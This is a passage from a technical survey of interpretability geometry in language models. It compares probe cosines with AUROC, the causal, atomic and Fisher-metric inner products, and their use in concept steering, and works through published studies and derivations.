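Ying and colleagues derive the relationship from the probe's signal-to-noise ratio on the target data. Suppose the target data have equally many positive and negative examples. Let d be the difference between the class means and S the average covariance within a class. For a probe with weights w, the signal-to-noise ratio is

s = w'd / √(w'Sw).

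This is the gap between the two classes' average scores, measured in standard deviations within a class.

To find the AUROC, take the score of a random positive example and subtract the score of a random negative one. The difference has mean w'd and variance 2w'Sw. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, the difference is positive with probability

AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

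For the cosine, we need the covariance of all the target data together. This includes the gap between the classes, so Σ = S + dd'/4. Let the reference probe be the Fisher probe r = S⁻¹d, which has the highest signal-to-noise ratio of any probe. That maximum is the Fisher distance F, with F² = d'S⁻¹d. Since Sr = d and d'r = F²,

w'Σr = w'd (1 + F²/4),

w'Σw = w'Sw (1 + s²/4),

r'Σr = F² (1 + F²/4).

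Dividing the first line by the square root of the product of the other two gives

cosine = [s/√(4 + s²)] / [F/√(4 + F²)].

When F is large, the denominator is close to 1 and the cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²), so the AUROC and the cosine both depend only on s. The last column of the table gives the linear approximation 0.5 + 0.564 × cosine. Its slope, 1/√π, matches that of the exact curve of AUROC against cosine at s = 0.

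| s | Cosine | AUROC | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As s increases, both the cosine and the AUROC rise quickly and then level off. Their curves have nearly the same shape, so a plot of one against the other is almost straight until the AUROC nears its maximum of 1. For negative s, the cosine changes sign and the AUROC becomes 1 minus its value in the table. A cosine of −0.45 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.24, so the probe ranks most pairs in the wrong order.

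The expression s/√(4 + s²) is also the correlation between the probe's scores and the target labels, coded as 0 and 1, because their covariance is w'd/4, the labels have a standard deviation of 1/2, and the scores have a variance of w'Sw(1 + s²/4). When the reference probe separates the classes almost perfectly, its scores are nearly a copy of the labels, so another probe's scores correlate with the reference scores almost exactly as they do with the labels.

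### Where the relationship fails

The failure that matters most for safety work involves differences in means. When Ying and colleagues used them as probes, R² fell from 0.98 to 0.79. The derivation uses Sr = d to replace w'Sr with w'd. If the reference is r = d instead, the term becomes w'Sd, which the signal-to-noise ratio does not determine. Many published refusal and sycophancy directions are differences in means, and putting them into the covariance-weighted formula treats displacements as probe weights. In the example above, this gives 0.9998 where the whitened cosine is 0. The appropriate matrix for displacements is the inverse covariance, even though it is hard to estimate.

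Using the within-class covariance S instead of Σ lowered R² to 0.83. With S, the cosine is exactly s/F, which does not level off the way the AUROC does. The cosine also depends on the target task's Fisher distance, so two probes with the same AUROC on different tasks can have quite different cosines.

Unequal class sizes change the slope. If a fraction p of the examples is positive, the factor of 1/4 in Σ becomes p(1 − p), which is about 25 times smaller when only 1% are positive. A single line fitted to simulations with between 0.4% and 50% positive examples had an R² of 0.84. Class imbalance would matter for monitoring deployed models, where deception may be rare. AUROC does not depend on the class proportions, so one solution is to give the two classes equal total weight when computing the covariance.

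A small Fisher distance also lowers the slope, which is 0.25 at the centre when F = 1, 0.40 when F = 2 and 0.56 when F is very large. Each task still follows its own nearly straight line, but in simulations with F between 0.1 and 2, a single line fitted to all tasks had an R² of only 0.67.

Every real task in the study had an F above 20, but this does not show that the concepts are that well separated in the model. Ying and colleagues computed F on the same half of the data they used to fit the reference probe. The data had thousands of coordinates and often fewer examples, so a probe could separate its training data under almost any labelling. Under the normal model, a true Fisher distance of 20 would allow an AUROC indistinguishable from 1 on new data, while an AUROC of 0.95 requires an s of only 2.3. The formula still applies, because the covariance and the reference probe come from the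 same half. But with many more examples than coordinates, F would approach its true value, and subtle concepts could follow lines with different slopes.

### What the angle adds to the AUROC

Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs labelled data from the target task. Anyone with those data can compute the first probe's AUROC directly, without training a reference probe or estimating a covariance. The angle is another way of expressing how well the first probe transfers to that task. It is a prediction in the limited sense that it is computed from one half of the data and matches the AUROC on the other half, but the first probe's AUROC on the half used to compute the angle would also predict its AUROC on the other half.

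If a paper reports poor transfer between two probes and then a low covariance-weighted cosine between them, the two results are largely the same evidence, so the cosine is not an independent explanation of the poor transfer.

Computing the covariance-weighted cosine between two existing probes requires only unlabelled activations, because Σ does not depend on the labels. The cosine predicts one probe's AUROC only if the other, the reference probe, is good on those data, and checking this requires labels. Ying and colleagues suggest obtaining the reference probe with an unsupervised method, so that the prediction would need no labels, but they leave this for future work.

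The same idea can help compare parts of a model that have no labels. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares attention heads by the matrices that turn their inputs into outputs. Each row of such a matrix acts on activations the way a probe's weights do. The paper therefore weights the input directions by how much the activations vary along them, so two heads count as similar if they do similar things to the inputs they receive.

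Two probes' scores can be highly correlated because the concepts occur together in the data, even if the model uses separate mechanisms for them. Even a probe that transfers well may read information that the model does not use. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, intervening with a truth direction trained to work across domains slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while the same intervention with most domain-specific directions increased it.

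## The causal inner product

Whitening and the covariance-weighted cosine base their inner product on how activations vary in a dataset. Park and colleagues instead start from the meaning of the concepts, and call an inner product causal if it makes two concepts orthogonal whenever either one can change in a text while the other stays the same. With some further assumptions, they derive such an inner product from the model's output vocabulary alone.

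### Measuring a concept and changing it

The theory covers only the last step of a language model, which computes the logit of each token y as λ'γ(y). The vector λ is the final normalised activation, here called the context vector.

In this theory, a concept is something that can vary in the next word while everything else stays the same, such as whether the word is male or female. A counterfactual pair is two words that differ only in the concept, like "king" and "queen" or "actor" and "actress". If the model represents the concept linearly, the differences γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(actress) − γ(actor) point in the same direction, g.

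The vector g, which we can call the concept's measuring direction, is a set of probe weights on the context vector. If the next word has to be "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are exactly λ'(γ(queen) − γ(king)), a positive multiple of λ'g. A probe trained on text can differ from g. If the French texts in its training data were mostly about men, the probe could use language as evidence of gender, but g comes only from word pairs that differ in gender.

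We change a concept by adding a displacement s, the steering direction, to the context vector. This should change the probability of that concept without changing the probability of any concept that is causally separable from it. Two concepts are causally separable if their values can occur in every combination. Gender and English-or-French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-or-French and English-or-Russian are not separable, because no word is both French and Russian.

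For separable concepts W and Z, Park and colleagues prove that

s_W'g_W > 0 and s_W'g_Z = 0.

Both are scores that probe weights give to a displacement, so they are the same in every coordinate system and need no inner product.

### How the inner product turns one into the other

Measuring directions are easy to get from word pairs, but steering directions are hard to get directly because they require pairs of prompts that differ in exactly one respect. A causal inner product lets us compute steering directions from measuring directions instead. By definition, its matrix M satisfies g_W'Mg_Z = 0 for all causally separable W and Z. The vector Mg_W therefore scores zero on every concept separable from W, and it scores above zero on W itself because M is positive definite. These are the two conditions for a steering direction. If W has enough separable partners to form a basis with it, only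 one direction meets both conditions, so Mg_W points in the same direction as s_W.

Take a vocabulary of four words in the plane:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king (0, 0) | queen (1, 0) |
| French | roi (1, 1) | reine (2, 1) |

The measuring direction is (1, 0) for female and (1, 1) for French, so their raw cosine is 0.71. Steering with (1, 0) raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but it also raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by 1. Suppose M has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). The two directions are then orthogonal under M, and multiplying (1, 0) by M gives (4, −4). Adding that vector raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 4 and leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged.

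### A formula from the vocabulary

To find M from the concepts themselves, we would need thousands of accurately estimated directions. Park and colleagues avoid this by assuming that if W and Z are separable, the scores s_W'γ and s_Z'γ are uncorrelated for a word drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. Learning that such a word is French, for example, should tell us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The scores could well be correlated in ordinary text, where some words are far more common than others.

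Let C be the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. Suppose that d mutually separable concepts form a basis, where d is the width of the model, and put their measuring directions, scaled to length 1 under M, in the columns of a matrix G. Orthogonality means that G'MG = I, so

M = (GG')⁻¹.

The steering directions are the columns of MG. Since the scores are uncorrelated, their covariance matrix G'MCMG is diagonal. Call it D⁻¹. Substituting for M and rearranging gives

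C = GD⁻¹G'.

If D is the identity, then C = GG' and M = C⁻¹. In the example above, M is the inverse covariance of the four words. If we delete "reine" from the vocabulary, female words are no longer equally common in both languages, and the angle between the two concepts under the new C⁻¹ falls from 90 to 60 degrees.

Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for choosing D. Setting it to the identity is convenient because the inner product is then C⁻¹, which can be computed without knowing any concepts. The d separable concepts are at 90 degrees to each other for any D, but the angle between two concepts that are not separable depends on D and is therefore partly a matter of convention. Suppose g₁ and g₂ are two of the basis concepts, with length 1 under C⁻¹. The mixtures g₁ + g₂ and g₁ − g₂ are orthogonal when D is the identity. If the first two entries of D are instead 1 and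 9, which the theory also permits, the cosine between the mixtures is 0.8.

The inner product also takes a different matrix on each side of the model, by the same rule as for probe weights and displacements.

| | Measuring directions | Steering directions |
|---|---|---|
| Where they belong | Unembedding vectors | Context vectors |
| Multiply by this, then take the ordinary dot product | C^(−1/2) | C^(1/2) |
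| Matrix for the cosine | C⁻¹ | C |

Here C^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is C. For two displacements u and v of the context vector, u'Cv is the covariance, over all tokens, between the logit changes that u and v cause. The causal cosine of u and v is the correlation between those changes.

### The test on 27 concepts

Park and colleagues tested the formula on LLaMA-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and uses vectors with 4,096 coordinates. They took 22 concepts from a collection of word analogies, such as verb to past tense and country to capital, and added four pairs of languages and a contrast between frequent and infrequent words. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, a word pair left out of the estimate aligned much better with the concept's direction than random pairs did. The exception was thing to part, as in "bus" and "seats".

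Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under C⁻¹. The exceptions formed blocks, with verb forms related to other verb forms and language pairs to other language pairs.

The Euclidean inner product also worked surprisingly well on the same model, with most separable concepts nearly orthogonal. Park and colleagues suggest that initialisation or a side effect of training may have left the unembedding vectors with roughly equal variance in all directions. The causal inner product still improved some results. It reduced the high Euclidean products between the frequent-to-infrequent direction and many separable concepts. It also increased the low Euclidean products of English to French with French to German and French to Spanish, all of which involve French. The difference was much larger in Gemma-2B, where only the causal inner product gave a sensible pattern, possibly because Gemma uses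 the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them.

To test steering, they used ChatGPT-4 to generate 15 prompts whose next word should be "king", then added C⁻¹g for the male-to-female concept to the context vector. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" rose, while those of "King" over "king" stayed about the same. After "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen", and at the higher steering strengths "king" was no longer among the five most likely words.

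Most of the steering result follows from the algebra, so it adds little independent confirmation. The target log-odds change in proportion to g_W'Mg_W, which is positive for every inner product, including the Euclidean one. The off-target log-odds change in proportion to g_Z'C⁻¹g_W, which was already near zero in the comparison of concepts. Park and colleagues also checked that the scores of male-to-female and English-to-French are uncorrelated over the vocabulary, but the covariance of those scores is s_W'Cs_Z = g_W'C⁻¹CC⁻¹g_Z = g_W'C⁻¹g_Z. The concept comparison, the off-target steering result and the correlation check therefore all measure the same number.

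### What the choice of inner product guarantees

For any set of linearly independent directions, there is an inner product that makes them orthogonal, as with the 11 refusal directions earlier. An inner product fitted to the 27 concepts could therefore have made all of them orthogonal regardless of what the model had learned. The causal inner product can be tested only on concepts that were not used to choose M.

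Park and colleagues' test meets this standard reasonably well. They computed C from the whole vocabulary, and their 641 word pairs contain at most 4% of its tokens. But whitening tends to make everything nearly orthogonal, whether or not it is a concept. Let x₁, ..., x_V be the centred and whitened vectors of V tokens. Their covariance is the identity, so the squares of all the dot products xᵢ'xⱼ, including those with i = j, add up to V²d. If the vectors have equal lengths, the average squared cosine between different tokens is

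(V − d) / ((V − 1)d).

For LLaMA-2, that corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.015, slightly below the 0.016 expected for random directions. This is the lowest typical cosine that 32,000 vectors can have in 4,096 dimensions, and an untrained model would reach it too. The 0.015 figure is approximate because token vectors differ in length, but we should still expect near-zero cosines between concepts by default after whitening.

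The evidence therefore has to come from the exceptions, and the theory's predictions for them are not always clear. For example, the capitalisation concept had noticeable inner products with several language pairs. Park and colleagues find this reasonable because German capitalises all nouns and English doesn't. But capitalisation and language are causally separable ("king", "King", "roi", "Roi"), so their inner product should be zero. These results can't test the theory if a zero counts as confirmation and a nonzero value is treated as interesting structure.

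### Random categories and untrained weights

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, extends the method to properties without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. It represents each property as a vector and predicts that the difference between a narrower concept and a broader one (mammal minus animal) is orthogonal to the broader one. It also predicts that the members of a category form the corners of a simplex, such as a triangle or tetrahedron. It reports support for its theory in Gemma and LLaMA-3, using over 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

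Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reran the method with the original code on concepts for which it should have failed:

- Five "categories" of about a hundred unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", gave the same orthogonality and the same simplices as real animal categories.
- Words for joy were spread around zero on the sadness axis, though one might expect opposites to have negative values there.
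- Random, untrained unembedding vectors produced the same geometry as trained ones.

To explain this, Golechha and colleagues consider a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening can then make all token vectors exactly orthogonal, so any invented hierarchy passes the test. Suppose the tokens are the letters a to f, with orthogonal vectors of length 1. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and represent a category by the average of its tokens. The blegg vector is then (a + b + c)/3, and its dot products with a and with itself are both 1/3. So a minus the blegg vector is orthogonal to the blegg vector, even though the category is arbitrary. Real models have many more tokens than dimensions, but in thousands of dimensions the same relations hold approximately.

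Park and colleagues replied that joy and sadness are causally separable. Some contexts make both "joy" and "sad" more likely, so the theory does not predict that the two directions are opposed. This is consistent with their definition, but it means that causal orthogonality is weak evidence of whether two concepts are related in meaning. The term "separable" is also flexible. Unless researchers decide which concepts are separable before measuring, they can call any nearly orthogonal pair separable afterwards.

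They also agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and added several to the second version of the 2025 paper, in October 2024. One replaces each concept's parent with a random one. The cosines were then no longer zero, which they took as evidence that high dimension alone does not explain the orthogonality. But the cosines would also be nonzero in the blegg example, because if the parent p has nothing to do with the child c, then (c − p)'p is about −p'p, which is far from zero. Using a random parent removes the nesting of one set of words inside another, and that nesting produces the orthogonality in the example.

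Another baseline shuffles the unembedding vectors among the tokens. This is the right comparison because it keeps the nesting but breaks the link between each vector and its token's meaning. The critics called the new shuffling controls much better but still worried about steering with a geometry in which opposites look unrelated.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) explains the hierarchy results differently. It finds that the leading principal components of word vectors separate broad categories first and narrower ones later, and derives this pattern from how often words appear near one another. The same pattern holds in large language models. On this account, the hierarchical geometry is real but doesn't require exactly orthogonal concept directions.

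### Moving concepts between languages

In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) asked whether the causal inner product helps carry a concept direction from one language to another. The plain method finds the rotation that best maps one language's vectors onto the other's. Their alternative whitens the vectors using the covariance of the first language's unembedding vectors, rotates them, and undoes the whitening using the second language's unembedding covariance.

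For comparison, Acharya and colleagues built fake covariance matrices with the real eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. If the causal geometry matters, the real eigenvectors should do better. Across 17 models and four language pairs, the real version beat the plain rotation 50.3% of the time, and the fake version beat it 51.0% of the time (p = 0.95 for the difference). They conclude that any benefit comes from damping high-variance directions in general.

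However, Acharya and colleagues' test applies the wrong transformation to its concept vectors. These vectors are differences between final-layer activations, so they count as context vectors, which Park and colleagues' transformation multiplies by C^(1/2). Acharya and colleagues instead multiply them by the inverse, C^(−1/2), which is correct only for unembedding vectors.

The mistake can make orthogonal directions appear almost opposite. Let C = diag(100, 1). The measuring directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) are orthogonal under C⁻¹, and their steering directions are (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1). Multiplying the steering directions by C^(1/2) correctly gives orthogonal vectors, (1, 1) and (1, −1). Mistakenly multiplying by C^(−1/2) instead gives (0.01, 1) and (0.01, −1), which have a cosine of −0.9998.

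So the result is not evidence against the causal inner product, because the experiment did not use it. A corrected version would swap the two powers, multiplying by C^(1/2) before the rotation and by C^(−1/2) after it. A smaller concern is that the matrices are averages of γγ' without the mean subtracted, with an extra 0.1 added in every direction. Where the eigenvalues are much smaller than 0.1, the matrix is almost a multiple of the identity, so real and random eigenvectors would have to perform alike. Another is that the two versions raised the cosine by only 0.0009 and 0.0010 on average, so there was hardly any benefit to attribute to the eigenvectors.

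Another finding in the same paper fits Park and colleagues' theory better. Differences between activations lay disproportionately along directions in which the unembedding vectors vary little. Differences between the unembedding vectors of concept pairs, which Acharya and colleagues examined in four models, tended to lie along directions in which the unembedding vectors vary more. They call this a dual geometry and suggest that the model rotates concepts from one region to the other as it processes text.

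The formula s = C⁻¹g predicts such a contrast without any rotation. In the example, (10, 1) has 99% of its squared length along the high-variance axis, and its steering direction (0.1, 1) has 99% along the low-variance axis. Trained probes fit the formula less well. As measuring directions, they should resemble the unembedding differences, but in Qwen2.5-3B they leaned towards low-variance directions about as much as random vectors did (−0.185 against −0.175 on the paper's index). Estimation noise could explain this, since poorly determined weights are close to random.

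### Twenty-eight language contrasts

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (*When Language Representations Interact*, 2026) applied the causal inner product correctly, to unembedding vectors. They used translated word pairs to study the 28 contrasts between eight Germanic and Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. They acknowledge that whitening in high dimensions can by itself produce near-orthogonality, and they base their argument on the exceptions, which tended to follow how closely the languages are related.

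Much of the pattern follows from arithmetic. Each of the eight languages has an average vector, and each contrast is roughly the difference between two of these averages. If the averages are all equally far apart, two contrasts have a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 when they share a language and 0 when they do not. This is the shared-baseline effect from the earlier three-point example. Any inner product that puts the languages at equal distances from each other would give the same pattern. The published heat maps show only the causal inner product, so we cannot tell from them whether it does better than the Euclidean one.

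Causal separability doesn't predict which inner products are zero either. English-or-Spanish and French-or-Portuguese share no language, but they are not separable under the original definition because no word can take a value on both.

Equal distances would not produce the exceptions. Kinship between languages and shared spelling are both plausible causes. The Spanish, Portuguese and Italian words for "house" are all "casa", and if the vocabulary has a single token for it, all three languages use the same unembedding vector. The English-to-Spanish and French-to-Portuguese directions would then look related even if the model encoded nothing about Romance languages. Removing identically spelled words would separate the two explanations.

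Marinov and colleagues also tried steering the models by adding the converted directions. This shifted the log-odds of the target words as expected, but gave only limited control over the text the models generated.

### The atomic inner product

In *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose an inner product for activations at any layer. They assume that each activation combines a few "atoms", basic directions from a much larger set, and they define the atomic inner product as one that makes the atoms orthogonal and equally long. If the atoms are the columns of a matrix B, the inner product's matrix is proportional to (BB')⁻¹, which is Park and colleagues' (GG')⁻¹ with atoms in place of separable concepts. They estimate this matrix by averaging hh' over 100,000 activations h and inverting the result, which is close to whitening but does not subtract the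 mean.

They justify the new atomic inner product by arguing that every invertible change of coordinates leaves a model's outputs the same. This is not true of the residual stream in an RMSNorm model. Their main evidence is the angles between activations for 128 names of people, places and other entities. Under the Euclidean inner product, the angles were centred well away from 90 degrees in every model family they tried. Under the atomic inner product, the centre moved to 90 degrees, and they conclude that this inner product captures the underlying geometry.

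That outcome was almost guaranteed. Let S be the average of hh' over activations h, and let m be the mean activation. Under S⁻¹, two independent activations have an average dot product of m'S⁻¹m, which is at most 1 because S is at least as large as mm' in every direction. Their average squared length is exactly d, the number of coordinates. The typical cosine is therefore at most about 1/d, or 0.0004 in a model with 2,304 coordinates. This holds for any data with the same S, including random numbers. The entity names came from a different source than the activations used to estimate S, so the result was not fully determined in advance, but it provides almost no evidence about atoms.

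Hu and colleagues point out that the atoms cannot all be orthogonal once there are more of them than dimensions. They settle for approximate orthogonality and search for atoms with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few directions. A follow-up, *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found that atoms that were easier to tell apart under the atomic inner product also tended to have clearer and more consistent meanings. This result is better evidence because the definition doesn't guarantee it, but the result does not show that the angle between two particular atoms is meaningful.

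The causal and atomic inner products can give very different values for the same two displacements. The causal one gives the most weight to directions along which token vectors vary, while the atomic one gives the least weight to directions along which activations vary. Calling both "the geometry" of a model obscures this difference in what they measure.

### Sycophancy, honesty and middle layers

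Most concepts in safety research have no single-word counterfactual pairs. Golechha and colleagues give sycophancy and truthfulness as examples. Whether "yes" is sycophantic depends on what the user said and what is true, so no pair of tokens differs only in sycophancy. "Honest" and "dishonest" are a pair, but the difference between them measures which word the model is about to write, and a model's output can be dishonest without containing either. Refusal comes closer to having such a pair because refusals often open with a recognisable word, but a few opening words are a weak basis for a concept direction. Acharya and colleagues also leave open whether their findings extend from word-level concepts to abstract ones such as honesty.

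The causal inner product also risks circularity. A model can refuse or answer a request whether or not it is harmful, so one could call harmfulness and refusal causally separable. But a causal inner product makes causally separable concepts orthogonal by definition, so we would learn nothing new about the model from a cosine of zero.

Safety researchers also usually take their directions from the middle layers, which Park and colleagues say they do not address. C describes how the unembedding vectors vary, but a displacement in a middle layer passes through many more layers before the unembedding, and those layers can rotate, amplify or cancel it. Even after the last layer, the final normalisation multiplies each coordinate by its gain, so we have to include the gains in C before using it for directions in the residual stream.

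## Measuring angles by effect on the model's output

The output-sensitivity metric is an inner product that accounts for all the layers between a displacement and the output. Two displacements are nearly parallel under this metric if small steps along them change the next-token probabilities in nearly the same way. Papers on steering usually call it the pullback Fisher metric.

### From a displacement to a change in probabilities

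Let z be the logits the model computes from an activation h, and let p be the resulting next-token probabilities. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to h. Adding a small displacement u to h changes z by about δ = Ju.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If A(z) is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, the KL divergence between the distributions before and after the change is

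A(z + δ) − A(z) − p'δ.

The gradient of A is p, so the first-order terms cancel. The matrix of second derivatives is F = diag(p) − pp', the Fisher information of the next-token distribution. For a small displacement, therefore,

KL ≈ ½ δ'Fδ = ½ u'Gu, where G = J'FJ.

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, point out that δ'Fδ is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Likewise, u'Gv is the covariance between the logit changes that u and v cause, so the cosine under G is their correlation. Raising every logit by the same amount gives zero variance, as it should, since it doesn't change the softmax output.

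Computing one such cosine takes only three runs of the model: one unchanged, one with a tiny multiple of u added to h, and one with a tiny multiple of v added instead. We subtract the unchanged run's logits from those of the other two and compute the probability-weighted correlation between the two differences.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, bases the choice of F on a theorem by Chentsov. The Fisher information gives the only metric on probability distributions, up to scale, that stays the same under transformations preserving statistical information. This determines how to measure a change in the next-token distribution, but not whether that distribution is the right output to measure.

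### Invariance under changes of coordinates

If we multiply the activations by an invertible matrix A and compensate in the rest of the network, J becomes JA⁻¹. The probabilities are the same as before, so F is too. The metric becomes (A⁻¹)'GA⁻¹, and for the transformed displacements

(Au)'(A⁻¹)'GA⁻¹(Av) = u'Gv.

The angle is therefore well defined even at reading points where the raw cosine is arbitrary. In a LayerNorm model, J maps the all-ones vector to zero, so subtracting each direction's mean is unnecessary.

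For probe weights the matrix is G⁻¹, but G is often singular or close to it. As with whitening, adding a small multiple of the identity before inverting makes the result depend on the coordinate system. Picozzi tested this in Pythia-410M by computing a steering direction in several coordinate systems. The results agreed to within one part in a trillion when the added matrix changed with the coordinates, but the median error was 1.23 times the length of the correct vector when Picozzi added a fresh identity matrix each time. Cosines between displacements avoid this problem because they use G without inverting it.

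### The last layer

For the context vector, the final normalised activation, the rows of J are the unembedding vectors γ(y). Writing m for their average under the model's probabilities,

G = Σ p(y) (γ(y) − m)(γ(y) − m)'.

G is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by its probability in the current context. If all tokens were equally likely, G would equal C, the matrix of the causal inner product for context vectors. The causal inner product therefore gives the most likely token the same weight as one the model would never produce in this context. It also works with logit differences, and Park and colleagues now acknowledge in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that holding some of these differences fixed does not keep the probabilities fixed, because they also depend on all the other logits.

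### An example with three tokens

Suppose a model has only three tokens, with unembedding vectors (1, 1) for "Sure", (−1, −1) for "Sorry" and (3, −1) for "The". The displacements u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) have a raw cosine of 0. Adding u changes the logits by 1, −1 and 3, and adding v changes them by 1, −1 and −1.

After a borderline request, the model might give "Sure" and "Sorry" a probability of 49.5% each and "The" 1%. Weighted by these probabilities, the variances of the logit changes are 1.08 and 1.00, and their covariance is 0.96, so the cosine under G is 0.96/√(1.08 × 1.00) ≈ 0.92. The two displacements differ mainly in their effect on "The", which has little influence on the cosine here because "The" is so improbable. The table compares this context with two others.

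| Probabilities of "Sure", "Sorry", "The" | Cosine under G | "Sure" after adding 0.1u | "Sure" after adding 0.1v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5%, 49.5%, 1% | 0.92 | 54.2% | 54.5% |
| 49.5%, 1%, 49.5% | −0.92 | 44.7% | 54.5% |
| One third each | 0 | 32.9% | 37.9% |

In the second context, the next token is likely to be "Sure" or "The", and the same displacements shift the balance between them in opposite directions. The angle in the last row is also the angle under the causal inner product.

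### How far GPT-2 is from Euclidean

In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed G for GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 coordinates. They compared G with the closest multiple of the identity, which would give Euclidean angles. The Frobenius norm of the difference (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) was more than 97% of the norm of G. They also computed an effective rank, an entropy-based count of the directions that contribute appreciably to G.

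| Layer | Difference from Euclidean | Effective rank | Share of 768 dimensions | Typical cosine of random displacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.6% | 18 | 2.4% | 0.40 |
| 6 | 99.4% | 29 | 3.7% | 0.33 |
| 9 | 97.8% | 117 | 15.2% | 0.17 |
| 11 | 98.0% | 131 | 17.1% | 0.18 |

A high value of the first measure is less dramatic than it sounds. Wang and colleagues prove that the measure equals √(1 − D/d), where D is the effective dimension used earlier for chance cosines, computed here from the eigenvalues of G. The difference would be 71% even if D were half of d, and D is actually only about 6 to 33, depending on the layer.

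The last column, which follows from the same values of D, matters more for interpreting angles. Two random displacements in GPT-2 typically have a raw cosine of about 0.04 but a cosine under G of about 0.4 at layer 3. A cosine of 0.4 under G at that layer would therefore not be evidence that two concepts are related.

In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the effective rank was about 3 to 6 out of 4,096. Wang and colleagues used a 50-dimensional approximation of G for these models, so the measured rank could not have exceeded 50.

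### Steering with the metric

If q is a probe's weight vector, steering along G⁻¹q raises the probe's score by a given amount with the smallest change in the next-token distribution, to second order. Under the Euclidean inner product, the steering vector is q itself. In GPT-2, the median raw cosine between the two vectors was only 0.13 at layer 3 and 0.45 at layer 11.

Wang and colleagues tested the metric on three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs". They steered with each method until the new form had a set share, from 30% to 90%, of the two forms' combined probability. They then measured the KL divergence among all the other tokens, which would ideally be zero. In GPT-2, the Euclidean version of their method disturbed the other tokens 1.30 times as much as the version using the metric in the median case, and ordinary differences in means disturbed them 1.42 times as much. Differences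 in means still did better in 31% of cases. At the early and middle layers of the two larger models, the Euclidean version caused 1.79 and 2.45 times as much disturbance, but at the deepest layers tested there was no significant difference.

These results support the metric, with some reservations. Verb endings are far simpler than honesty or refusal, and the test used only contexts where the three most likely next tokens were all forms of the chosen verbs. The steering vectors were also not exactly G⁻¹q, because Wang and colleagues fixed the raw cosine between each vector and q at 0.3 in GPT-2 and 0.5 in the larger models to make steady progress. Their method therefore still depends partly on the stored coordinates.

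They also tried using the last layer's metric at earlier layers, without the derivative of the layers in between. In GPT-2 this caused 1.35 to 2.72 times as much disturbance as the full metric, and at three of the four layers it was worse than the Euclidean version. This is a reason not to apply an inner product built from the unembedding vectors, including the causal one, to directions from middle layers.

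Picozzi found much larger advantages. Across 16 models, steering in repeated small steps along the Euclidean direction accumulated about 11 to 127 times as much KL divergence as steering with the metric. The target changes were much smaller, at most 0.4 in the log-odds between two answers, and the steering vectors had no fixed component along q. Those differences could explain much of the gap between the two studies.

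### A different angle for every input

Both J and p depend on the activation, so G does too. In the three-token example, this dependence changed the cosine from 0.92 to −0.92. A claim about the angle between two concepts under G is therefore incomplete unless it includes the inputs used to compute G.

One response is to average G over many inputs. The average keeps G's invariance and can be useful for steering. Picozzi averaged G over four reference prompts and used the result to learn steering vectors from four other prompts, one set to reduce sycophancy and one to favor true answers. In all four models, the vectors had the intended effect on average across eight new prompts.

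But averaging G over contexts can hide relationships between the effects of two displacements. If the first two contexts in the example are equally common, their covariances cancel and the cosine under the average G is exactly 0, even though the effects are strongly related in both contexts. A distribution of cosines over inputs would be more informative than the cosine under an average metric.

### Larger steps

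G describes the effect of infinitesimal steps. In the first context of the example, adding 0.1u has almost the same effect as adding 0.1v. But adding 2v makes "Sure" 98% likely, while adding 2u makes "The" the most likely token, at 52%, because u raises the logit of "The" three times as fast as that of "Sure".

The approximation is very accurate for small enough steps. Picozzi compared predicted and measured KL divergence in 99 combinations of model, layer and prompt, and found a median ratio of 1.000. As the steps grew, the metric's measured advantage over Euclidean steering fell from 92% to 76% of the predicted advantage. In practice, steering often uses steps large enough for the response to level off. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) finds that behaviour follows an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases, and is roughly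 linear only near zero.

The metric can still rank larger changes by their effect on the output. In each of 303 trials on Pythia-410M, Picozzi removed one sparse autoencoder feature from an activation. The KL divergence predicted from G had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured KL divergence, compared with 0.896 for the feature's activation strength.

### Later tokens

An honest reply and a deceptive one may begin with the same words, so a displacement from honesty to deception could have almost no effect on the first token but a large effect on the tenth. The displacement's angle with another concept may therefore depend on where in the reply we compute G.

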